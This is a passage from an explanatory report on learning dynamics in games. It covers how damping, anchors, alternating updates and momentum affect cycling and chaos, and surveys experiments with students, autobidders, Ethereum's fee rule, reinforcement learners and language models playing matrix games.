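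In cyclic games, the conserved quantity H also bounds the speed of convergence. When H is measured from the resting point instead of the Nash equilibrium, the terms that cancelled without damping still cancel, and the damping makes H fall at a rate of at least τH. H therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−τt) from any mixed start. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, proved the same exponential rate for a class that includes all two-player zero-sum games, even those with hidden information and sequential moves, such as poker.

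The area argument does not extend to general games with more actions. With n actions each, volumes shrink n − 1 times as fast as with two, but in three or more dimensions a system can shrink volumes and still be chaotic, as the Lorenz system does. Galla and Farmer's random games with 50 actions could be chaotic even though the players gradually forgot past payoffs.

### The price: a shifted resting point

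At a resting point, τa = m(y − y*) and τb = k(x − x*), so each player chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/τ). McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this idea in 1995 as quantal response equilibrium. Players make mistakes, but rarely ones that lose much payoff. In a cyclic game, the resting point is the Nash equilibrium only if both players mix evenly at that equilibrium, as in matching pennies.

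Perolat and colleagues illustrate the shift with a biased version of matching pennies. It is zero-sum, and row receives 1 or 10 when the players match and loses 1 when they don't:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | −1, 1 | 10, −10 |

Here m = 13, k = −13 and x* = y* = 11/13. Solving the two resting equations gives:

| τ | x | y | Total the players could gain by switching |
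|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.892 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.431 | 0.632 | 3.2 |

The damping pulls column towards an even mixture. At τ = 1, column plays action 1 about 90% of the time only because row plays its own action 1 less often than x*, which gives column's action 1 a steady advantage. For small τ, row's shift from x* is proportional to τ. No player can gain more than τ ln 2 by switching strategy, since its strategy maximizes its payoff plus τ times an entropy that is never above ln 2. A smaller τ reduces the error but slows convergence.

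Unequal temperatures can cause a larger error. Suppose row's advantage from action 1 is y + 0.1, so action 1 is dominant, and column's is x − 0.8, so column prefers action 1 only if x is above 0.8. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play action 1. But if row's temperature is 0.2 and column's is 0.02, play can also settle where row plays action 1 only 62% of the time and column almost never does. Row's randomness keeps x below 0.8, so column plays action 2, which leaves row with only a small advantage from action 1. Kianercy and Galstyan show that such extra resting points disappear when both temperatures are low enough. They also prove that with equal temperatures, a game with a single Nash equilibrium has a single resting point.

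### Forgetful drivers on two roads

When players update in separate rounds, the damping must also outweigh the outward drift that each step causes. In cyclic games, enough forgetting does this for any given small step size. The two-road traffic game differs because its instability comes from overshooting.

If drivers forget a fraction α of their log-odds each day, the rule becomes

a′ = (1 − α)a − L(x − x*).

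Let x̄ be the resting share on road 1. It always lies between x* and 1/2. Near it, one day multiplies a small deviation by 1 − α − L·x̄(1 − x̄). When drivers overshoot, this number is negative, and forgetting makes it more negative. The resting point therefore attracts traffic only if

L·x̄(1 − x̄) < 2 − α.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023), in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, prove that forgetting always lowers the largest stable L. If x̄ attracts nearby traffic, it attracts every mixed start. For roads with x* = 0.4, their formulas give:

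| Forgotten per day, α | Largest stable L | Share on road 1 at that L | Traffic at very large L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.33 | 0.400 | chaotic |
| 0.25 | 7.22 | 0.412 | chaotic |
| 0.5 | 6.14 | 0.425 | two-day cycle |
| 1 | 4.04 | 0.450 | two-day cycle |

Raising L moves the resting share closer to x*, but traffic stops settling there before the share reaches x*. Without forgetting, drivers with any given L still settle if the roads are unequal enough. This is no longer true with forgetting, and at α = 0.5 traffic fails to settle on any pair of roads once L is above about 37.

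The benefit of forgetting appears only after stability is lost. Suppose L is very large, so that nearly all drivers are on one road each day, and x* is below 1/2. A day with road 1 full lowers the log-odds by L(1 − x*), and a day with road 1 empty raises them by only L·x*. Without forgetting, one empty day can't make up for one full day, so traffic can't alternate daily. With forgetting, only a fraction 1 − α of the fall remains a day later. One empty day is enough if x* > (1 − α)(1 − x*), which means

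x* > (1 − α)/(2 − α).

By symmetry, x* must also be below 1/(2 − α). Bielawski and colleagues prove that when x* is inside this range and L is large enough, a single two-day cycle attracts all mixed starts except a countable set that lands exactly on x̄. When x* is outside the range, a large enough L produces an orbit of period three and therefore Li–Yorke chaos. The theorem covers only large L. In their simulations, some intermediate values of L give attracting four-day cycles even when x* is inside the range.

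The forgetting needed grows quickly as the roads become less equal. Drivers must forget more than 18% per day when x* = 0.45, more than 33% when x* = 0.4, and about 70% when x* = 7/30, the example used earlier. Camerer and Ho estimated that people forget between 0 and 20%. At 20%, forgetting removes chaos at large L only if x* lies between 0.444 and 0.556.

Traffic that forgetting makes predictable can still have a high cost. On the two-day cycle at very large L and x* = 0.4, nearly everyone takes road 1 one day and road 2 the next, and the cost is 2.08 times the equilibrium cost. Without forgetting, the average share must equal x*, which caps the cost at twice the equilibrium cost even when traffic is chaotic. Forgetting also removes the guarantee about averages. Bielawski and colleagues prove that from some starting points the running average of the damped costs, which include the entropy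 term, never converges.

### Shrinking the damping

Lowering τ as play proceeds can remove the bias. It is hard to choose how fast to lower it, because a smaller τ slows convergence and requires smaller steps.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, give a limit on the step for a rule they call magnetic mirror descent. With two actions and multiplicative weights as the base rule, it is

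a′ = (a + η·m(y − y*) + ητc) / (1 + ητ),

where c is the log-odds of an anchor strategy towards which the damping pulls play. With c = 0, this is forgetting. In two-player zero-sum games, if η is at most τ divided by the square of the largest payoff, the total KL divergence of play from the resting point shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per round.

In matching pennies, the theorem covers step sizes up to η = τ. At η = τ, the calculated convergence rate near the equilibrium equals the rate the theorem guarantees. With η = τ = 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium halves every 139 rounds. Play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it for any η below 2τ/(1 − τ²), roughly twice the theorem's limit.

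At the largest step the theorem allows, play settles in a number of rounds proportional to 1/τ², while the remaining bias is proportional to τ. Halving the bias therefore takes about four times as many rounds. If τ falls too quickly, play can't keep up with the moving resting point, and if it falls too slowly, the bias shrinks slowly too. According to *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023), it is also hard to choose a learning rate that suits a shrinking perturbation, so methods of this kind often fail to converge quickly.

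### Moving the anchor

The alternative is to keep τ fixed and move the anchor. Play settles at the resting point for the current anchor, that point becomes the new anchor, and the process repeats. If the old anchor is at log-odds a, the new one satisfies

a_new = a + m(y_new − y*)/τ.

This is multiplicative weights with step size 1/τ, except that row responds to column's next strategy instead of its current one. That change turns the outward spiral into an inward one. Near the equilibrium of a cyclic game, each move multiplies the distance to equilibrium by 1/√(1 + Ω²), where Ω = √(|mk| x*(1 − x*) y*(1 − y*))/τ. This factor is below 1 for every τ.

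In the biased matching pennies with τ = 1, starting from an even anchor, the successive resting points are (0.675, 0.902), (0.835, 0.915), (0.879, 0.874), (0.869, 0.839), (0.849, 0.834) and (0.842, 0.842). After six anchor moves, both probabilities are within 0.005 of 11/13. With τ = 10, play settles faster at each resting point, but the anchor takes about 49 moves to halve its distance from the equilibrium.

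Perolat and colleagues prove that each time the anchor moves, its total KL divergence from the equilibrium falls by at least the divergence between the new anchor and the old one. The anchors converge to a Nash equilibrium if every equilibrium gives all actions positive probability. They conjecture that this condition is unnecessary.

### Agents that play poker

Averaging strategies over time is the usual way around cycling, but it is difficult when each strategy is a neural network. Perolat and colleagues therefore tried damping on four small games of hidden information. They scored the strategies by adding up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, so 0 is a perfect score.

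In Leduc poker, a simplified game with 936 distinguishable situations, decaying the damping from 1 to 0.05 produced a score of 0.10, where lower is better. The best earlier result was 0.12, from an agent based on fictitious play, and the other learning algorithms in a standard software library scored no better than 0.2. Training could diverge when the damping was low. With fixed damping and an anchor replaced every 75,000 steps, training converged even under very strong damping, so the exact strength mattered less.

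Sokota and colleagues first checked that their rule approaches quantal response equilibria exponentially fast, using matrix games from the board game Diplomacy with up to 50 actions per player. They then used it to find Nash equilibria in Leduc poker and three other small games, once with shrinking damping and once with a moving anchor. Both versions matched or beat counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard method for solving poker, but CFR⁺, an improved version of that method, did better than both. In Leduc poker, their rule reduced each player's average possible gain to 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 rounds, while a later version of Perolat and colleagues' method had needed 200,000.

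Sokota and colleagues tested the rule with neural networks on versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Players trained with it were much less exploitable than players trained with two established learning algorithms. With one of these, proximal policy optimization, players did not reliably become harder to exploit with more training. The exponential convergence theorem assumes exact payoffs, and it does not cover this version of the rule, which updates the strategy separately at each decision.

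Unlike optimism, damping helps when payoffs are noisy. Suppose the players in matching pennies see only each other's coins. Each toss adds 4η² to the variance of a player's log-odds, while damping removes a fraction 2ητ of the variance per round, so it settles near 2η/τ. For optimistic players, the variance settled near 4 at every small step size. With η = 0.01 and τ = 1, a damped player's probability of heads typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.035, and a smaller step size reduces the difference further. The impossibility theorem of Muthukumar and colleagues doesn't apply, because a player with fixed damping is not a no-regret learner.

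### Taking turns

All the rules so far update both players at once. If column instead waits for row's new strategy before responding, play stops spiralling outward without any damping. Take gradient ascent in matching pennies with η = 0.1, and write u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2:

u′ = u + 0.4v, then v′ = v − 0.4u′.

Substituting these into u² + v² + 0.4uv shows that it never changes. Its level curves are tilted ellipses. Starting from (0.5, 0.8), play stays between 0.274 and 0.335 from the equilibrium, so it never reaches the edge. With simultaneous updates, the distance grows by 7.7% per round and play reaches the edge in eight rounds.

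Under alternating play, the averages converge even though the play itself doesn't. Each round changes x by 0.4v, and x can't leave the range from 0.194 to 0.806, so the average of y over T rounds is within 1.53/T of 1/2. The same bound holds for the average of x, and the step size doesn't have to shrink.

For multiplicative weights, each half of an alternating round shifts one player's log-odds by an amount that depends only on the other's. This shift preserves area exactly, so the equilibrium can't attract play. Near the equilibrium of any cyclic game, play circles without spiraling in or out as long as the turning rate ω is below 2. Someone who computes both strategies can alternate the updates without extra work, but two separate players would need to agree on who moves first.

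### Negative momentum

Momentum adds a fraction β of a strategy's previous change to its next one. When β is negative, each update partly undoes the one before. Perolat and colleagues list negative momentum among the remedies for cycling and credit it to Gidel and colleagues (2019).

In a cyclic game, negative momentum alone is not enough. For small steps and β between −1 and 0, each simultaneous round still increases the distance from the equilibrium, by a fraction ω²(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)³). With alternating moves, the distance instead shrinks by a fraction ω²|β|/(1 − β)³ per round, which is largest at β = −1/2. In matching pennies with multiplicative weights and η = 0.1, the rules compare as follows near the equilibrium:

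| Rule | Distance from the equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Plain, simultaneous | doubles in 139 rounds |
| Negative momentum (β = −1/2), simultaneous | doubles in about 930 rounds |
| Alternating | stays within fixed bounds |
| Negative momentum (β = −1/2), alternating | halves in about 470 rounds |
| Optimistic | halves in 137 rounds |
| Damped, τ = 0.1 | halves in 139 rounds |
| Damped, τ = 1 | halves in 8 rounds |

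Strong damping looks best here only because the equilibrium is at the center, where damping causes no bias.

### Beyond zero-sum games

The poker, Hex and tic-tac-toe experiments all used two-player zero-sum games. Perolat and colleagues prove their theorems for a somewhat broader class, which they call monotone games. These include many-player games in which every pair plays a zero-sum game, and games in which each player's payoff splits into a part that depends only on its own strategy and a part that depends only on the others'. Coordination games and Jordan's three-player game are not monotone.

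In two-by-two games, the calculations above depend only on the product mk or on the weights |k| and |m|, so they hold for every cyclic game, whether or not it is zero-sum. In a coordination game, the mixed equilibrium remains unstable under alternating moves, and play leaves it for a pure equilibrium.

Jordan's game, which is unstable even in continuous time, is harder to stabilize. Taking turns doesn't help. The equilibrium is still unstable at every step size, and with η = 0.1, differences between the players grow by 2.6% per round, the same as with simultaneous moves. With small steps, negative momentum of −1/2 slows this growth by only a third. Damping subtracts τ from each growth rate, so play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it if τ is above 1/4. The threshold in Shapley's game is 1/6. In both games the equilibrium is an even mixture, so damping doesn't shift it.

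For versions of these games with an off-center equilibrium, a moving anchor would be needed to remove the bias, and the damping can be too weak or too strong. In Jordan's game, play settles for a given anchor only if τ is above 1/4, but the anchor approaches the equilibrium only if τ is below 1/2. Convergence with a moving anchor doesn't contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem, because the theorem concerns rules that depend only on current strategies, and a moving anchor also depends on past play.

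## Do cycles appear outside the theory: laboratories, auctions and trained agents

Students, advertising software and trained agents may not follow the exact formulas used by the learners in the previous sections, so only experiments and records of real play can show whether they cycle.

### Rock-paper-scissors in continuous time

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, had groups of eight students play versions of rock-paper-scissors against the average strategy of their own group. A colored triangle on each screen showed the current payoff of every possible mixture. They ran 11 sessions of 25 three-minute periods each.

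The two main games have the same equilibrium, with rock and paper at 1/4 each and scissors at 1/2. Each cell gives a student's payoff in the unstable game, then in the stable game:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60 / 36 | 0 / 24 | 66 / 66 |
| Paper | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 | 30 / 30 |
| Scissors | 0 / 24 | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 |

In the unstable game, the losses relative to a tie add up to five times the wins. The stable game reverses this ratio. If players move steadily towards their best response, play should spiral into the equilibrium in the stable game and approach a triangular limit cycle, related to Shapley's loop, in the unstable one. Under replicator dynamics, the swings in the unstable game should be wider and reach the edge of the strategy space.

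The students' strategies cycled in both games. In one treatment, strategies took ten seconds to move from one pure action to another, and a typical period contained about ten cycles. When the experimenters reversed which action beats which, the cycles reversed direction. Cycles were wider in the unstable game than in the stable one, but in every treatment they were smaller than the predicted triangle.

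This favors damped learners over plain ones. If students choose noisy best responses, as in quantal response equilibrium, the unstable game has a limit cycle inside the triangle that grows as their choices become more precise. But the same model predicts that cycles in the stable game die out, whereas they shrank over the periods and then persisted about 0.1 from the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that large adjustment steps kept them going. Chance could also explain them, because random choices by eight people can keep setting off cycles that would otherwise fade.

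Average play was close to the equilibrium in the stable game. In the unstable game it deviated from the equilibrium toward the triangular cycle's average, which was the better predictor overall. As in Jordan's game, players earned more by cycling than they would have at the equilibrium. Students in the unstable game earned between 48.8 and 50.7 on average, depending on the treatment, compared with 48 at the equilibrium and 51.1 on the triangle.

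When students instead chose in 20 separate rounds per period, play in the stable game had no significant direction of rotation. Two earlier experiments with separate rounds had also found no cycles. In one of them, 30 groups of eight students played 100 rounds each.

### Rock-paper-scissors in rounds

A larger experiment did find cycles when people played in separate rounds. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, each student played a random member of their group and saw only the result of their own match. A tie paid 1, a loss paid 0, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group.

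Each student played the three actions about equally often, as in the equilibrium, but the group's mix of actions tended to rotate from rock to paper to scissors. At the average speed, one lap took 32 to 56 rounds, depending on the payoff. Of the 59 groups analyzed, 48 had a net rotation in this direction.

In theory, the equilibrium repels play when a win pays less than 2 and attracts it when a win pays more. But the speed of rotation did not depend significantly on the payoff, and it was slightly higher in the second half of the session than in the first. An unstable equilibrium therefore can't be the main cause of the rotation.

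The cycles probably came from how students reacted to the last round. Winners usually repeated their action. When a win paid 2 or more, losers most often switched to the action that would have beaten their last opponent. In a group with too much rock, paper players win and stay, while scissors players lose and switch to paper, so the group moves towards paper. A simple model using the measured reaction probabilities gave average speeds between 0.017 and 0.035, close to those observed. The researchers measured these probabilities in the same groups, so the match shows that such reactions are enough to produce the cycles but doesn't test the model on new players.

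This looks more like remembering only one round than like the slow forgetting that Camerer and Ho estimated with experience-weighted attraction. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review of these experiments, notes that nobody has explained how the reaction probabilities change with learning. Until someone does, the model describes the students' habits during one session and may not hold if they play longer.

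Noise makes such cycles easy to miss. Groups with the same payoffs differed in cycling speed by about as much as the average speed, so a single group is weak evidence. Sessions average only five to nine full cycles, enough to detect a direction of rotation across many groups but far too few to distinguish chaos from a noisy cycle.

### Automated bidders in small auctions

Many advertisers set a target return on each dollar they spend and leave the bidding to a program called an autobidder, which tries to win as much value as it can while meeting the target. Autobidders commonly bid each item's value times a single multiplier m. They raise m when the value they win exceeds what they pay, and lower it when they pay too much.

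Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, study this method in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Their smallest example has two bidders and two items. Each bidder values its favorite item at v, which is more than 1, and the other item at 1. If both use the same multiplier, each wins its favorite and pays the other's bid, which is m. The rule is then

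m′ = m·e^(η(v − m)).

The logarithm of m changes by −η(m − v), just as the log-odds in the two-road game change by −L(x − x*), so the bidders overshoot in the same way. Near the resting point m = v, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − ηv. With v = 2, bids settle if η is below 1. At η = ln 3 (about 1.10), m alternates between 1 and 3. The paper's theorem guarantees an orbit of period three, and hence Li–Yorke chaos, for η of at least ln 5 (about 1.61).

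The average price is still v, by the same argument that fixes average traffic. In simulations, average revenue matched equilibrium revenue even when bids were chaotic.

This example works only if the bidders start with identical multipliers, because otherwise the gap between the logarithms of their multipliers grows each round by η times the difference between the multipliers. It also depends on multipliers below 1, which never benefit a bidder. If the software doesn't allow them, the chaos disappears and bids settle into a two-round cycle.

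A second example needs only one bidder. It faces many small items, each worth 1 per unit, with minimum prices spread evenly upwards from 0. At multiplier m, it wins m units of value and pays m²/2. Gradient ascent gives

m′ = m + η(m − m²/2).

This is a rescaled version of the logistic map, the textbook example of chaos. Bids near the resting point, m = 2, converge to it if η is below 2. Since m stays bounded, its average must equal the average of m²/2, so variation in m pushes both averages below 2. At η = 3, where the map is fully chaotic, both averages are 4/3 on typical paths, so the value the bidder wins and the auctioneer's revenue are each a third lower than at the resting point.

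Both examples need large steps, but Anagnostides and colleagues show that chaos can also occur in continuous time. They prove that auctions can be designed so that autobidders match, as closely as desired, the rates of change of any system in a broad class of bounded systems in which each nonlinear term depends on one variable. The class includes Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behavior. Their auction version of the circuit links six multipliers and needs specially designed items and minimum prices.

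The theorem covers the imitation but does not prove that the resulting auction is chaotic, since small errors in the rates of change can still lead to very different paths. The evidence for chaos is numerical. The researchers estimated a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.14 and found that the auction appears to meet a geometric condition for chaos, which they did not verify with rigorous error bounds.

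These results come from constructed auctions, not bidding records. Real autobidders may use smaller steps, limit their multipliers or face changing competition. Instability in the model is a reason to look for it in real markets, but doesn't show that it occurs there. The paper also cites earlier proofs that related bidding rules achieve, on average, at least half of the best possible welfare even if bids never settle.

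### Ethereum's fee rule

Ethereum offers a better test because its records are public. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger to which a network of computers adds one block of transactions at a time. Since August 2021, a rule known as EIP-1559 has set a base fee that every transaction must pay. If a block is larger than its target size, the fee rises for the next block, and if it is smaller, the fee falls. With b for the base fee, g for the block's size and T for the target, the rule is

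b′ = b·(1 + d·(g − T)/T), with d = 0.125.

A block can be at most twice the target, so a full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. The step d plays the same role as η.

*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) showed that Ethereum's base fee can settle or become chaotic, depending on demand and on d, which sets how strongly the fee responds to block size. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* that if the fee doesn't settle, blocks exceed their target size on average, but by no more than about 6.27%.

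One full block and one empty block together multiply the fee by 1.125 × 0.875 ≈ 0.984, so the fee would keep shrinking if there were equal numbers of each. If all blocks are either full or empty, about 53.1% must be full for the fee to stay within bounds, which puts the average size 6.27% above the target. This is the upper limit, because blocks of intermediate size bring the average closer to the target. If the rule instead multiplied the fee by (1 + d)^((g − T)/T), the average would meet the target exactly, even when the fee moves chaotically.

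The limit depends only on d. *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (2026) reports that Ethereum has since doubled its target from 15 million to 30 million units of computation, but the doubling does not change the percentage.

The records agree with the bound. Leonardos and colleagues found that blocks were about 2.9% above the target at first and about 2.0% above it after Ethereum changed how it creates blocks.

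The fullness of individual blocks also varies widely. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) examined about 115,000 blocks from the first weeks of the new rule. In one calm stretch of 450 blocks, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei, a small unit of Ethereum's currency, while blocks swung between empty and full. Over the whole period, 24% of blocks were more than 95% full.

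An overshooting rule would produce these swings, but they don't prove chaos. In simulations by Leonardos and colleagues with one pattern of demand, the fee alternates between two values at d = 0.125 and is chaotic mostly above 0.3. Irregular arrivals of transactions also make blocks uneven. The researchers suggest that one reason for the smaller excess is that blocks now come at fixed intervals instead of random ones.

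Reijsbergen and colleagues also simulated a rule that shrinks the step size d while recent blocks are near the target on average and raises it when demand jumps. This rule cut the share of nearly full blocks from 23% under the standard rule to 5%, which supports the idea that the step size causes much of the swinging, at least in their model of demand.

Whether the real rule counts as stable depends on the measure, because on a single chain fees can be steady from block to block while block sizes vary. *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems* (2026) cites earlier work as confirming that the rule is stable on a single chain, but studies systems of several chains.

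### Reinforcement learners

Reinforcement learners adjust their behavior according to the rewards they receive. One common method, Boltzmann Q-learning, follows the damped replicator equations when its steps are small, so it should settle in matching pennies. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that another method, policy gradient with a baseline, reduces to replicator dynamics when averaged over many samples. That method should therefore circle in the same game.

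*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies a game with two matching pennies states, with the players' roles reversed between them. Without exploration, learners who care only about immediate rewards follow a closed cycle in each state. If they also value future rewards, the two states affect each other, and small differences in the starting strategies grow over time. Exploration suppresses this and brings play to a mixed equilibrium. This agrees with the theory of damping, but the paths come from the learning equations, not from independently trained agents.

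*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) studies agents trained in repeated matching pennies, including simulated human players who weigh gains and losses differently. Across 30 runs, one type of simulated human ended up favoring one action over the other by up to nine to one, but rewards stayed almost even. The policies varied little between runs, so this isn't the widening spiral of multiplicative weights. However, the measurements cover the last 5,000 steps, so they could miss a slow cycle within that period.

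Cycles also appear among learners who see only their own rewards. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), agents choose routes through a network, observe only their own travel times and keep exploring at a constant rate. Their play cycles, and the paper attributes this to the learning process rather than to an equilibrium in which players cycle on purpose.

### Language models

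Language models read a description of the game and its history, then write a move. They don't necessarily adjust their strategies in proportion to past payoffs.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had each of four small open models play a copy of itself in four two-by-two games. Each of the 19,200 simulated pairs played ten rounds under one of six descriptions of the situation. In half the pairs, the agents could exchange a short message before each move. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, arranged differently in each game. None of the games is cyclic, so multiplicative weights with small steps would settle on a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point.

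Without messages, agents changed their action between rounds this often:

| Game | Class | Qwen | Granite | Gemma | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | dominance-solvable | 85% | 95% | 44% | 52% |
| Snowdrift | anticoordination | 99.5% | 98.5% | 54% | 43% |
| Stag hunt | coordination | 93% | 81% | 17% | 25% |
| Harmony | dominance-solvable | 99.8% | 93% | 13% | 28% |

Independent coin tosses would change sides at most half the time, but 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched after every round.

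In snowdrift, this alternation resembles that of the two-road drivers. Most pairs that alternated perfectly switched actions together, as would two identical learners using multiplicative weights with a step above 3. But this doesn't explain the alternation in harmony, where the first action's payoff is always at least 3 higher. A learner that responds to payoffs should not keep leaving that action, yet both Qwen agents alternated in 591 of 600 pairs.

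Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to avoid repeating their last output, but they didn't test this by varying how the prompts present earlier rounds. Messages reduced switching from 64% to 19% on average without changing any payoff. In a separate analysis of Qwen's action probabilities, even irrelevant text in place of the message reduced expected switching somewhat. This suggests that the wording of the prompt causes much of the alternation.

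These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six newer models, with reasoning, in a matching-pennies game with unequal prizes. Row earns 2, 4 or 8 times the base prize if both players choose action 1. In this report's notation, x* is always 1/2, while y* falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and 1/8, so raising row's prize should change only column's behavior.

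In the row role, every model instead moved towards the larger prize. At a prize of 8, the models chose action 1 in 95% to 99.7% of replies, similar to the 96% of people who did so in an earlier experiment. At a prize of 2, most models chose whichever action came first in almost every reply. The models' choices looked evenly mixed only because Foster varied the order of the options.

Even when Foster told the models what probability to give an action, none followed it reliably without a random-number tool. With the tool they came close to the stated probabilities, but in the game most could still lose to an opponent who learned their habits. Foster also cites a 2026 study in which language models playing matching pennies settled on one action almost every time.

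Foster's models played each game only once, so the experiment can't show cycles. It does show that one assumption of the learning theory can fail, because an agent that can't randomize can't play a mixed strategy. People also randomize imperfectly. According to the research Foster reviews, groups in laboratory games often come close to the equilibrium frequencies but individuals do not, though professional tennis players and penalty takers come closer.

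*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that reasoning models can predict their opponents from past play and respond well, which should bring play close to a Nash equilibrium over time. These agents use the history of play, so Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem doesn't apply. The paper tests models against copies of themselves in five repeated games, ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to marketing promotions. Its conclusion depends on the models forming accurate forecasts and acting on them, which the alternating agents in harmony did not do.
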